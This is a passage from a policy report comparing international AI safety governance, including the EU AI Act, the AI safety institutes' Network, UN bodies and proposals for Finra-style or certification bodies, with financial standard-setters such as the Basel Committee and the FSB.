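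The EU's technical standards have been slower. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025. The standards concern high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to choose job applicants. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers, so without one it has to work out for itself what the law requires.

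The two bodies missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the most delayed standards, including letting members publish a text after one successful vote instead of two.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that a law postponing them came into force six days earlier. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The first postponement is 16 months, or four doublings at the faster rate. It spared companies from having to comply without standards, but people whose job applications an AI system rejects will wait longer for protection, and companies that prepared on time gained little from it.

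The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with no duties for developers of general-purpose models. Legislators added those duties during the negotiations, and the duties began to apply on schedule in August 2025. The Code of Practice that explains how to meet them took a little over nine months to write. It was about ten weeks late, but the technical standards have taken much longer.

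The Code's drafting method probably saved time. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations could comment, but independent experts chosen by the Commission wrote the text, and no participant could veto it. The Code also mostly concerns process, such as what a safety framework must contain, so the drafters did not need to agree on what score counts as safe for every test.

### The FSB's AI practices

The FSB finished a text on AI even faster in 2026. On 10 June it published draft practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms that use AI, and gave firms and other interested parties six weeks to comment. Michelle Bowman, who chairs the FSB committee responsible, said members had worked on an "accelerated timeframe" to keep up with the technology (FSB, 2026). The final version followed on 15 October, 127 days after the draft, which is about one doubling at the faster rate.

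The draft had 12 practices, including assessing the risk of each use of AI, keeping records, testing systems throughout their use, and planning for the failure of an outside supplier. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) described them as a "menu" from which firms could choose according to their size and the risks involved.

The short consultation still changed the text. The FSB dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that AI agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB also advised firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) reports that the FSB plans to update the practices as necessary.

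A financial body can therefore act within months when it collects good practices rather than setting a new standard. The FSB did not ask any state to change its laws, so members had less reason to argue over the wording. They could also build on the FSB's 2017 and 2024 studies of AI in finance.

The FSB saved time by leaving out the features that let outsiders check compliance with Basel standards. A firm can pick some practices and ignore the rest without breaking a promise, and reviewers have no national rules to compare with the FSB's text. The Network's members also finished their guidance on automated tests quickly, five months after their February 2026 consensus, but outsiders have the same difficulty checking compliance with it.

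The FSB also said in June that it had not designed the practices for recent risks from frontier models, though some of them would help. On 1 September its chair, Andrew Bailey, called cyber risk from those models the most immediate AI concern for the financial system, according to Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). He said the FSB was still considering what more it could do.

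### Faster ways to update a standard

Negotiators could agree on broad principles first and add technical annexes later. In September 2008, the Basel Committee published principles for managing liquidity, a bank's ability to pay what it owes on time. It agreed on a numerical liquidity standard in December 2010, but banks did not have to start meeting it until 2015. Supervisors therefore had some common guidance more than six years before a common minimum took effect. For AI, the principle could require developers to test for severe risks before release and before risky internal use, and an annex could list acceptable tests. Until the annex exists, though, a government can claim that almost any test satisfies the principle.

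Someone then has to keep the annex current. States could delegate this to a smaller body, so that they don't have to renegotiate the whole text whenever a test becomes saturated. The FSB already updates its list of important banks every year, using a scoring method that changes much less often. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, states can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. The change binds all parties six months after they are notified, without further ratification. However, the Protocol is a treaty, and members of a soft-law body could ignore a vote they had lost.

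Delegation also lets officials weaken a rule quickly. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations unless the Parliament or Council objects, which could help the Act keep up with new training methods. But the Commission used a similar power to offset the effect of the market-risk rules on European banks. An AI body with delegated powers should therefore have to publish its reasons for changing a requirement, and perhaps meet a stricter test for loosening one than for tightening it.

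A standard could also require a review when models reach a certain capability. Basel III has a comparable trigger for banks. When lending grows unusually fast relative to the economy, national authorities consider whether banks should hold extra capital, usually up to 2.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets. The authorities use the credit figures as a guide and can depart from them.

This is a good approach for AI, because evaluators can disagree about what a model can do and developers may have reasons to report a low score. If two institutes found that a model could do something the standard's drafters had not anticipated, members would have to meet within, say, 30 days, but they would not have to accept a particular restriction. A false alarm would take up a meeting and some staff time, but a missed capability could leave an old standard in place, so members should also review the text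 at least once a year.

Expiry dates force members to review a rule, but the rule can lapse even if most of them want to keep it. An American law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, despite broad support, because Congress was deadlocked over the budget. If renewal needed consensus, a single state could end an AI standard by refusing to agree. A safer design would put an expiry date only on the technical annex and keep the old annex in force until members adopt a new one.

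Some dangers may not leave time even for an accelerated review. In March 2020, 16 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the governors who oversee the Committee postponed the final Basel III package. But this gave banks relief, which is easier to agree on than a new burden. A closer precedent is the interim capital standard the Committee adopted in 2012 for banks' exposures to central counterparties, the clearing houses that stand between the two sides of a trade. The Committee revised this standard in 2014, after members had had more time to work on it.

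AI institutes could prepare a similar measure. If they confirmed that a model could break out of common test environments, developers might have to keep such models off the internet for 90 days while evaluators investigated. A mistaken restriction could delay useful work, and governments might be tempted to keep renewing it, so each renewal should require new evidence.

An emergency measure would be fast only if regulators already had the power to apply it. The European Commission has that power for models on the EU market, but the British and American institutes would have to rely on developers' consent or wait for their legislatures to act.

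## Legitimacy: who decides, who is heard and who answers

Bodies that write non-binding standards depend heavily on others accepting them, because a state that thinks a standard is unfair can ignore it. Suppose three AI institutes agreed within a week to keep a dangerous model off the internet. Hospitals and firms in more than a hundred countries might lose a service they relied on, although their governments had no part in the decision. Those governments might accept the decision if they trusted the institutes, but nothing would oblige them to.

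### Participation, procedure and results

A body is legitimate when people accept its authority and are justified in doing so. Political scientists usually trace legitimacy to three sources. Fritz Scharpf distinguished participation, where the people a decision affects have a say in it, from results, where the decision solves their problem. Vivien Schmidt added procedure, where officials decide openly, avoid conflicts of interest and explain their decisions.

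A body can be legitimate in one way but not in another. The nine members of the committee that sets British interest rates are unelected, but they publish their votes and reasons, and the public can judge them by the inflation rate. All 193 member states can speak and vote in the UN General Assembly, but governments often ignore its resolutions.

The financial networks relied mostly on results for their legitimacy. Few people minded that officials from 13 countries met in private in Basel as long as banks seemed sound. Ortino notes that EU policymakers kept using private standard-setters despite similar doubts about who controlled them, probably because the standards worked.

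### Rules made elsewhere

Kenya has never had a seat on the Basel Committee, but in 2013 its central bank adopted Basel III's capital conservation buffer, an extra 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. It may have wanted the buffer anyway, since its minimum capital requirement was already stricter than Basel's. The Financial Action Task Force gave Kenya less choice when it put the country on its grey list in February 2024. Kenya belongs only to the Task Force's affiliate for eastern and southern Africa, so it had no seat of its own when members agreed on the standards or the listing.

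In a 2004 survey by the Financial Stability Institute, which the Basel Committee and its host bank had set up, 88 of 107 jurisdictions outside the Committee said they planned to adopt Basel II. Anyone could comment on the drafts, and some outsiders met the Committee in a liaison group, so Ortino goes a little too far in writing that the Committee's members had not consulted such countries. But these countries took no part in the decision, and the text suited them badly. For example, Basel II's standard method set many risk weights by credit rating, and hardly any companies in poorer countries had a rating.

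### Large banks and their models

Banks' influence on Basel II is easiest to see in the rules on internal models. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula for the risk of trading losses. Large banks objected that their own models measured this risk better, and in 1996 the Committee let them use those models. The banks and their main association, the Institute of International Finance, then pressed for similar treatment of loans, which Basel II gave them. When 26 American banks calculated the effect of the proposed rules, the median bank found that its minimum capital would fall by 26 percent. This alarmed American regulators, who delayed the rules and added temporary limits.

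Ortino blames the Committee's procedure for the influence of large banks and financial associations. The procedure lacked transparency and accountability, so they could press regulators in ways that smaller interests could not. He quotes Rodrik's view that economists and finance experts would have written much stricter rules.

The evidence of capture is not conclusive, however. Regulators had their own reason to want models, because banks had learned to exploit the crude weights of 1988. They also refused some of the banks' requests, such as permission to use models that lowered capital requirements for a diversified set of loans. Kevin Young, who studied the lobbying, concluded in 2012 that banks had excellent access to the Committee but often failed to get what they asked for. Ortino himself thinks regulators relied on the banks partly because they did not fully understand the markets.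 If so, excluding lobbyists would not have been enough, because regulators would also have needed their own expertise.

### Parliaments and settled texts

Legislators often saw a Basel standard only after officials had agreed on it. In 2003 members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill to make American regulators settle on a common position, under the Treasury's chairmanship, before negotiating in Basel. Congress never passed it. In 2016 the European Parliament similarly asked for regular discussions to set guidelines for EU negotiators before major talks.

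Powerful legislatures can influence how their countries adopt Basel standards. The European Parliament helped keep the discount for small-business loans that the Basel Committee's reviewers had criticised, and opposition in Congress helped defeat the first American version of the final Basel III package. Legislators elsewhere have less influence. Kenya's central bank introduced the capital buffer through guidelines that it could issue without a parliamentary vote, so members of parliament had no obvious occasion to debate it.

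### Authority after 2008

In June 2007 the British regulator allowed Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, to use its own models under Basel II. The models lowered its capital requirement, and in July it announced a 30 percent rise in its interim dividend. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their money, and the government nationalised it the following February. Northern Rock had lost access to the short-term market funding it depended on, a risk the Basel capital standard did not cover.

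Failures like this damaged the networks' main claim to authority. According to Ortino, the Committee lost much of the legitimacy it had drawn from results. Some governments stopped treating its minimum capital requirement as sufficient. In 2010, a Swiss expert commission proposed total capital of 19 percent for the country's two largest banks, far above the new Basel requirement.

Ortino points out that the Basel Committee's mandate and influence nevertheless grew after the crisis, and that G20 leaders lent it political authority by endorsing Basel III in November 2010. Governments evidently preferred keeping a discredited standard-setter to starting again. The AI institutes could not count on the same patience, because no regulator or bank would have to rewrite thousands of pages of rules if their Network disappeared.

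### What the reforms changed

The Committee grew from 13 to 27 jurisdictions in 2009, adding members including Brazil, China, India and South Africa. In 2011 the FSB set up six regional groups, where its members discuss their plans with officials from about 70 other jurisdictions. Both bodies also publish drafts for comment.

More people gained a hearing through these reforms than gained a share in decisions. Only FSB members can adopt an FSB text, regardless of a regional group's views. South Africa is still the only African member of either body. Public consultation mostly attracts people with the money and staff to answer technical questions, so banks and their associations tend to write many of the replies.

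Ortino accepts that a wider membership could make standards fairer and easier for more countries to adopt, but he leaves open whether it has. He thinks the reforms did not solve regulatory capture, the excessive influence of a few jurisdictions, or the absence of people from outside finance. The Committee's record supports his caution. Its oldest and most powerful members are the ones that have been slow to adopt the final Basel III package, and giving India a seat could not change that.

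### Kenya's place in the Network

The AI Network has a much narrower membership than the Basel Committee. The Network's ten members contain roughly one in seven of the world's people, compared with about three in five for the Committee's 28 jurisdictions. China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria are not members of the Network.

Kenya is the network's only African member, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, represented Kenya at the launch. He said Kenya joined to share knowledge and avoid fragmented governance "that could hold back innovation", according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

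Kenya probably has less capacity to use its seat than the other members. The International Science Council (2026) reported in February that the country had a national AI strategy but no dedicated AI law, and that most of its AI research money came from foreign grants and multinational companies. In September it was still moving towards an AI policy (Kimaiyo, 2026). A government in this position can contribute to a joint test but would struggle to check an American or British evaluator's claim about a frontier model.

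Kenya's seat has still been useful. The Network's multilingual tests included Kiswahili, which commercial evaluators might easily have skipped. But Kenya has no mandate to speak for the rest of Africa, and nobody has asked Nigerians or Egyptians whether they share its views.

Exclusion from the Network does other states little harm for now, because its guidance is only advice. The harm would grow if large buyers, insurers or regulators began to require tests that follow the guidance. UK AISI describes the first guidance document as support for third-party evaluators, and an evaluator in Lagos might one day lose customers for using a different method. Countries outside the Basel Committee came under its standards in much the same way.

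### Companies that sign and companies that open the door

Developers have a more formal role than banks had in Basel II, because they signed the Paris Declaration beside heads of government. Companies outnumber states on the Canadian government's list of signatories, and civil society has only four signatories. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) names them as LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. Al Bayan noted that no official EU representative took part, although the EU regulates several of the companies.

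Public signatures help because a company that has signed cannot easily claim later that nobody consulted it. But voters and victims of AI incidents had no comparable say, and companies have a strong interest in keeping promises vague.

Canada shows how closely a government can be involved with a company that its own institute evaluates. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has a memorandum of understanding with the developer Cohere on research and testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. In the autumn of 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a federal investment of $1.6 billion in Cohere, as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports. Canada and Cohere then signed the same AI safety declaration. If the institute found a serious flaw in a Cohere model, the finding would reduce the value of the government's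 investment.

None of this shows that the institute has treated Cohere leniently. Governments also own shares in banks and still supervise them. But AI institutes also need the goodwill of the companies they test. *U.S., U.K. AI Safety Institutes to jointly develop tests* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported in April 2024 that eight developers had promised Britain access to their technology. Banks influenced Basel II because they knew more than their regulators. AI developers also know more than their regulators, and they can decide whether the regulator's evaluators get access to their technology.

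### What the public can read

ISED suggests that evaluators share different levels of detail with three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and the Network's members, can receive more sensitive details under controls, and the developer may need to know every vulnerability. The Canadian institute also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. This is good advice for the institute itself, because its government is investing in a developer.

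This division makes sense, but people outside governments and companies have to take much on trust. They cannot tell whether an evaluator withheld a passage because it would help an attacker or because it would embarrass somebody. Sometimes, as in the Network's third joint exercise, evaluators do not name the models they tested. Bank supervisors also keep many of their findings secret, but a bank's customers can at least read its capital ratio.

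A Basel capital standard eventually reaches a legislature or a rule-making agency, where its opponents can fight it, but an AI developer's voluntary promise may never come before legislators, so nobody has to defend its wording or report on whether the company kept it. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that he agreed with everything in the Paris text but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

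The AI institutes have not yet had a failure comparable to the 2008 financial crisis, and they might fare badly if they did. They have few members and keep many of their tests confidential, so their authority depends on results, as the Basel Committee's did before 2008. Their successes are mostly invisible, but everybody would notice if a model they had tested caused a catastrophe.

### The UN panel and Dialogue

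In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies with far wider participation, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) requires the panel to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and present it to the Dialogue, where governments and others discuss it.

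The panel has stronger procedural rules than any the Network has announced. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Members must disclose conflicts of interest and choose co-chairs from both richer and poorer countries, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN’s AI Modalities Resolution count*.

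Despite good rules, states quarrelled over the appointments in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that Ukraine suspected a conflict of interest because Russia's nominee managed a state-owned bank. The United States objected to the whole panel and asked for a recorded vote, calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It lost the vote 117 to two, with only Paraguay on its side. The Assembly had created both bodies without a vote six months earlier.

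The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations. ITU had described the Dialogue beforehand as giving every government "an equal seat". Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. They found it unclear how far the organisers would use those suggestions.

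The United States did not attend, and the participants made no binding decisions. The co-chairs reported four areas of emerging agreement, all of which a government could accept without changing anything it does. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, governments broadly agreed that AI has promise as well as wide-ranging implications, that gaps in infrastructure and skills need investment, that human rights and children need protection, and that nobody can govern AI alone.

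The UN bodies therefore operate alongside the Network more than they fix its problems. A government that objects to a test method can say so in Geneva, but the evaluators who wrote the method have no duty to respond. Equal representation also matters less to a government that cannot examine the technology. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the panel's preliminary report warned that many developing countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. Training may help these countries more than another meeting would. JKUAT, a Kenyan university, reports that it is a founding member of a UN-supported network for building AI skills, which opened in Geneva on 5 July.

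### Do small groups work better?

Supporters of small expert groups can point to the UN's own record. Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the UN's panel, said the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). That makes the report credible but may make it bland. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) complained that the panel's definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who develop and train the models. Aneja and Gupta likewise found that the panel and the Dialogue rarely made clear who was responsible for the harms they discussed. By contrast, the Network's ten members quickly agreed on guidance that evaluators can use.

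Speed is an advantage when models change within months. But a small group has to persuade outsiders afterwards, and in several fields this has gone badly.

Laboratories around the world had shared influenza samples through the World Health Organization for about half a century when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples around the start of 2007. It complained that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. Governments did not settle the dispute until 2011, when they agreed on a framework that linked the supply of virus samples to a share of the vaccines.

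The United States, Japan, the EU and eight other countries negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement largely in secret. After protests across Europe, the European Parliament rejected it in July 2012 by 478 votes to 39, and it never came into force. Because the agreement was a treaty, the Parliament had a veto that it would not have over a soft-law declaration.

International tax rules are a less clear case. Rich and large economies wrote reforms between 2013 and 2015, then invited other countries to join talks on the next stage. In October 2021, 136 of the 140 participants accepted a new deal, but Kenya and Nigeria did not. African governments then led a campaign for a separate UN tax convention, and in November 2023 a UN committee voted 125 to 48 to start negotiating one. Still, most of the countries excluded from the first stage had accepted the 2021 deal, and American reluctance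 did more to stall part of it than African objections did.

By contrast, the 1988 capital accord spread widely among countries without a seat on the Committee. Their banks needed the trust of foreign lenders and regulators, while the Committee needed little from those countries. In the disputes over bird flu and counterfeiting, the small group needed something that only outsiders could provide, such as virus samples or a parliament's consent. Exclusion seems to reduce compliance most when the small group depends on outsiders in this way.

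Whether a small group can set AI standards without other countries depends on the task. Ten institutes can work out how to calculate a margin of error without help from Indonesia. They would need Indonesia's help to run a system of incident reports, because a dangerous failure might first appear in a hospital in Jakarta. Officials there may not bother to report it if they never receive warnings in return. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argues that a few large economies cannot decide AI governance alone. That claim is doubtful for test methods but probably right for incident reporting.

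### Safeguards

A small group can fix some of these weaknesses and still keep most of its speed. The simplest way to reduce exclusion is to give states seats on the subjects that affect them. The Network could reserve a few places for regions without a member, let governments in each region choose who fills them, and pay for staff and training. Without that funding, the new members would probably have little influence. The Atlantic Council suggests that regional networks build their own expertise and feed it into common standards, and it mentions the Smart Africa AI Council as a possible start. Aneja and Gupta want the UN Dialogue to hold recurring regional meetings with their own mandate and resources.

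To limit industry influence, institutes should publish their meetings with developers, the terms on which they get access, and any money or staff that passes between them. European commissioners have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists since 2014, so the burden is bearable. Disclosure lets outsiders discount an institute's verdict or ask for a second one, though it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If a government has invested in a developer, another country's institute should test that company's models. The British institute would be an obvious choice to test the models of Cohere, in which Canada has invested, because it already works with the Canadian institute.

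Parliaments need to see a text while officials can still change it. In Britain, ministers normally have to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it, but they can sign a declaration on AI without showing it to Parliament. Ministers could send a draft to a committee for two or three weeks, answer its objections in writing, and then report each year on what they and the companies had done. An emergency measure could start at once if ministers had to explain it to the committee within days.

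When rules fail, people are more likely to keep trusting a body that has published its reasons, including its replies to the objections it rejected. The published reasons also help investigators find out what it misjudged. The IMF has had an independent evaluation office since 2001, and in 2011 the office reported that groupthink was one reason IMF staff had not seen the financial crisis coming. AI institutes could agree that independent investigators will examine any serious accident involving a model they have tested, with access to the confidential test results. They should agree on this before an accident, because afterwards both the institute and the developer would have reasons to resist.

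## Proposals to model AI bodies on financial ones

AI governance lacks a body responsible for arranging investigations after accidents or giving unrepresented regions a seat. Several people have proposed creating one modelled on a financial body.

*AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation* (Prakash, 2024) reports that in January 2024 Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, said governments could apply some lessons from financial coordination to AI. He wanted a common international response but did not propose a new body. Microsoft invited experts on finance, aviation, nuclear power and other fields to compare the institutions in those fields. It concluded in *Global Governance* (2024) that the useful question was which governance functions AI needs, not which institution to copy.

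### Two stability boards

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) watches the whole financial system for dangers that could spread. In August 2023, Ian Bremmer, who runs a political risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the developer Inflection AI, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board to do this for AI. Under their proposal in *The AI Power Paradox*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, national regulators and standard-setters would support the board. It would also deal directly with the largest technology companies, much as financial officials give special attention to the most important banks.

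Bremmer and Suleyman said little about what the board could do to a company that refused to cooperate. The board would depend on national regulators who already had power over developers, and on governments willing to share warnings. It could build shared expertise, but it would not make unsafe conduct more expensive.

Robert Fay, a former Bank of Canada official, proposed a Digital Stability Board in 2019 at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. He intended it mainly for online platforms and data. Governments, regulators, standard-setters and civil society would take part. The board would coordinate standards and monitor new risks, and members would write the standards into their own laws. As with the FSB, the main sanction would be pressure from other members.

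The FSB can coordinate because the Basel Committee and similar bodies already write detailed standards. The Network is the closest equivalent to those bodies in AI, but it only offers advice to evaluators. A Digital Stability Board could add regular monitoring and peer review, but it would first need standards for members to adopt.

### Certifying states

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set safety standards and help national regulators apply them. Its members would be states and perhaps companies and other groups. Monitoring could range from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres. A middle option is the approach of the Financial Action Task Force, which checks whether states have adopted suitable rules and sometimes whether they enforce them.

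Member states might get access to advanced models or computing power, and they could refuse AI imports from states the organization had not certified. This would create some of the economic pressure to comply that AI governance lacks. But it would work only if the states with the best models and chips agreed to share or withhold them for the sake of safety. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group could deal with urgent risks first, but warn that this may make it harder to enlist other countries later. The 1988 capital accord spread widely even though a small group founded it, so the warning may apply less to states that need the group's markets.

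Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues developed the idea of certification in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would audit how well each state oversees its developers and certify states rather than companies or models. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states and could stop exporting specialised chips to them.

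The idea draws on aviation as well as on the Task Force. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how states oversee their airlines, but national governments impose any bans. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator found that its Mexican counterpart fell short of ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but could not add new ones until September 2023, after Mexico changed its aviation law. The United States was a large market for Mexican airlines, which gave Mexico a strong reason to comply.

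Certification therefore needs a common measure of good oversight and large host jurisdictions that are willing to close their markets. With these, it would add peer review and a financial penalty for states that did badly.

### The 2026 proposal for a Finra

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra). Finra is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and Finra can fine or expel them. It is a different kind of precedent from Basel because it is backed by national law.

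TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would fund the FINRA-style body Hassabis proposes, and that most of its board would be independent experts. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

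The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, similar to the aviation regulator, with legal power to block unsafe models. The White House Accord in September created neither body.

Hassabis's body would create a common set of tests and have the backing of the most important home jurisdiction, which the stability boards could not count on. But foreign governments would have no vote on the standards, and American industry would fund the body that examines it. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why Chinese developers would submit to it, since the only stated incentive is access to the American market. The previous month, China had called for a global organisation open to all countries.

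The table also includes the Manchester Compact, which the British government wants the G20 to agree on in 2027.

| Proposal | Members | Addressee | Monitoring | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geotechnology Stability Board | National regulators and standard-setters, working with large companies | Regulators and companies | Shared watch for AI crises | Largely unspecified |
| Digital Stability Board | Governments, regulators and standard-setters, with civil society taking part | National authorities | Reports on risks and on how members apply standards | Pressure from other members |
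| Advanced AI Governance Organization | States, perhaps with companies and others | Mainly national regulators | From self-reports to inspections | Possible loss of imports, models or computing power |
| International AI Organization | States | States | Audits of national oversight | Import bans and limits on chip exports |
| Hassabis's standards body | American experts, industry, government and open-source representatives | Frontier developers | Tests before release | None at first, later exclusion from the US market |
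| Manchester Compact | G20 members, or a smaller group | States and developers | Independent experts, with details undecided | None announced |

### A model released without the agreed test

Suppose that in 2029 all the Network's members except the United States adopt a certification scheme. Each promises to pass a law requiring an independent test before a developer releases a frontier model. A Japanese developer then releases one without the test.

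If evaluators had to list every completed test in a public register, outsiders could notice within a day that a developer had released a new model without one, because the model would be missing from the register. The developer might claim that it had only updated a model that had already passed, so the rule would have to define what counts as a new model, perhaps by how much extra computing power the developer used to train it. If the developer used the model only inside the company, outsiders might not find out until an employee told them or something went wrong.

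After a public release, officials would act in this order:

1. Japan's regulator orders the developer to withdraw the model until an evaluator has tested it, and fines the company. Japan's current AI law sets no penalties, so Japan would have needed a stronger one to be certified.
2. If the regulator does nothing for 30 days, reviewers from other members ask the Japanese government to explain and publish its answer.
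3. If the answer is poor, the other members vote on whether to suspend Japan's certificate. Japan has no vote.
4. If they suspend it, each member restricts sales of Japanese models under its own law.

The reviewers might find step 3 difficult. Libnanews reports that after the Paris meeting in November 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Japan might argue that its own procedure was as good as the agreed test.

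Now suppose the developer earns $50 million a month from its older models in the other member states. The new model would add $20 million a month worldwide, $12 million of it in those states. Waiting a month for the test would have cost the developer $20 million. The table compares that loss with three penalties, leaving out fines and damage to the company's reputation.

| What other members block | Cost to the developer | Chance of the penalty needed to deter it |
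|---|---|---|
| The new model, for the month the late test takes | $12 million | Does not deter, even if certain |
| The new model, for at least three months | $36 million | More than 56 percent |
| All frontier models from Japan, for three months | $186 million | More than 11 percent |

If members simply blocked the model until it passed evaluation, the developer would do better to break the rule, because it could keep selling the model at home during the evaluation. A minimum suspension would remove that advantage only if the developer thought members would impose it more often than not.

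Blocking all Japanese models would be a much stronger deterrent. It would also put pressure on the Japanese government, because other Japanese developers would lose sales through no fault of their own and demand that it act. If those companies earned $100 million a month in member states, they would lose another $300 million in three months. Under the two milder penalties, the government would suffer little more than a bad review.

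However, the penalty would also hurt members' own hospitals and firms that use Japanese models, so members might vote for a milder one. They would hesitate even more if the developer were American, because their companies depend more on American models and the US government could retaliate.

Under Hassabis's plan, an American standards body would notice an untested American release just as quickly, but it could do nothing while participation was voluntary. Once the test was compulsory, the US government could keep the model out of the developer's home market. This would be expensive for the developer but need not harm the government's interests abroad. If a Chinese company published the weights of an untested model, Americans could still download them.

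### Could bank supervisors supply the pressure?

Bank supervisors already have legal powers over some of the companies that buy AI. In a letter dated 28 August 2026, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that many countries lack procedures for controlling how companies develop, release and deploy frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*. He said differences in countries' laws and defences could themselves create vulnerabilities, because a cyberattack could spread through suppliers that banks share.

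Bailey was asking ministers to deal with companies that the FSB's members mostly do not supervise. The FSB said it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". In October Bailey told ministers that the safe adoption of AI by financial firms would remain on the FSB's agenda in 2027, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026).

So far, supervisors have concentrated on banks' defences. The European Central Bank asked eurozone banks for plans to deal with the new threats by 31 October. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* reports that Canada's bank supervisor told banks to apply its existing guidelines on technology, resilience and outside suppliers. Neither measure requires developers to test models before releasing them.

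Supervisors could go further and tell banks to use a frontier model only if an independent evaluator has tested it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) could encourage its members to do the same, and peer reviewers could check whether they had. This would use existing financial expertise and powers to create some market discipline in AI.

The EU already has some of the powers that an AI body modeled on financial ones would need. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets European authorities inspect technology suppliers they consider critical to finance. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the authorities can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum is about $1.1 million a day, or $200 million in total. As a last resort, national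 supervisors can make banks stop using a supplier. The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Banks alone may buy too little to persuade a developer to wait for the test. If they accounted for a tenth of the hypothetical Japanese developer's sales in other member states, losing their business for three months would cost it about $19 million, slightly less than waiting would. Banks also may not want to refuse an untested model if they need it to find weaknesses in their software before attackers do.

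The bigger problem is that an attacker can use a dangerous model even if no bank buys it. Bank supervisors could require tests of whether a model can help with hacking, which threatens banks directly, but they would have trouble using laws about financial stability to justify tests for biological weapons. The Basel Committee met a similar problem with climate change, where American officials resisted giving it a larger role. In June 2025 it made its framework for disclosing climate risks voluntary. Bank supervisors could therefore support a requirement for outside tests, but they could not replace an AI regulator.

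### The G20 in Miami and Manchester

The G20 created the FSB at a summit in London in April 2009, under Gordon Brown. His successor Andy Burnham hopes to follow that example when Britain presides over the G20 in 2027, according to Enikos.gr. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* describes four "guardrails" for the proposed Manchester Compact:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
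- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

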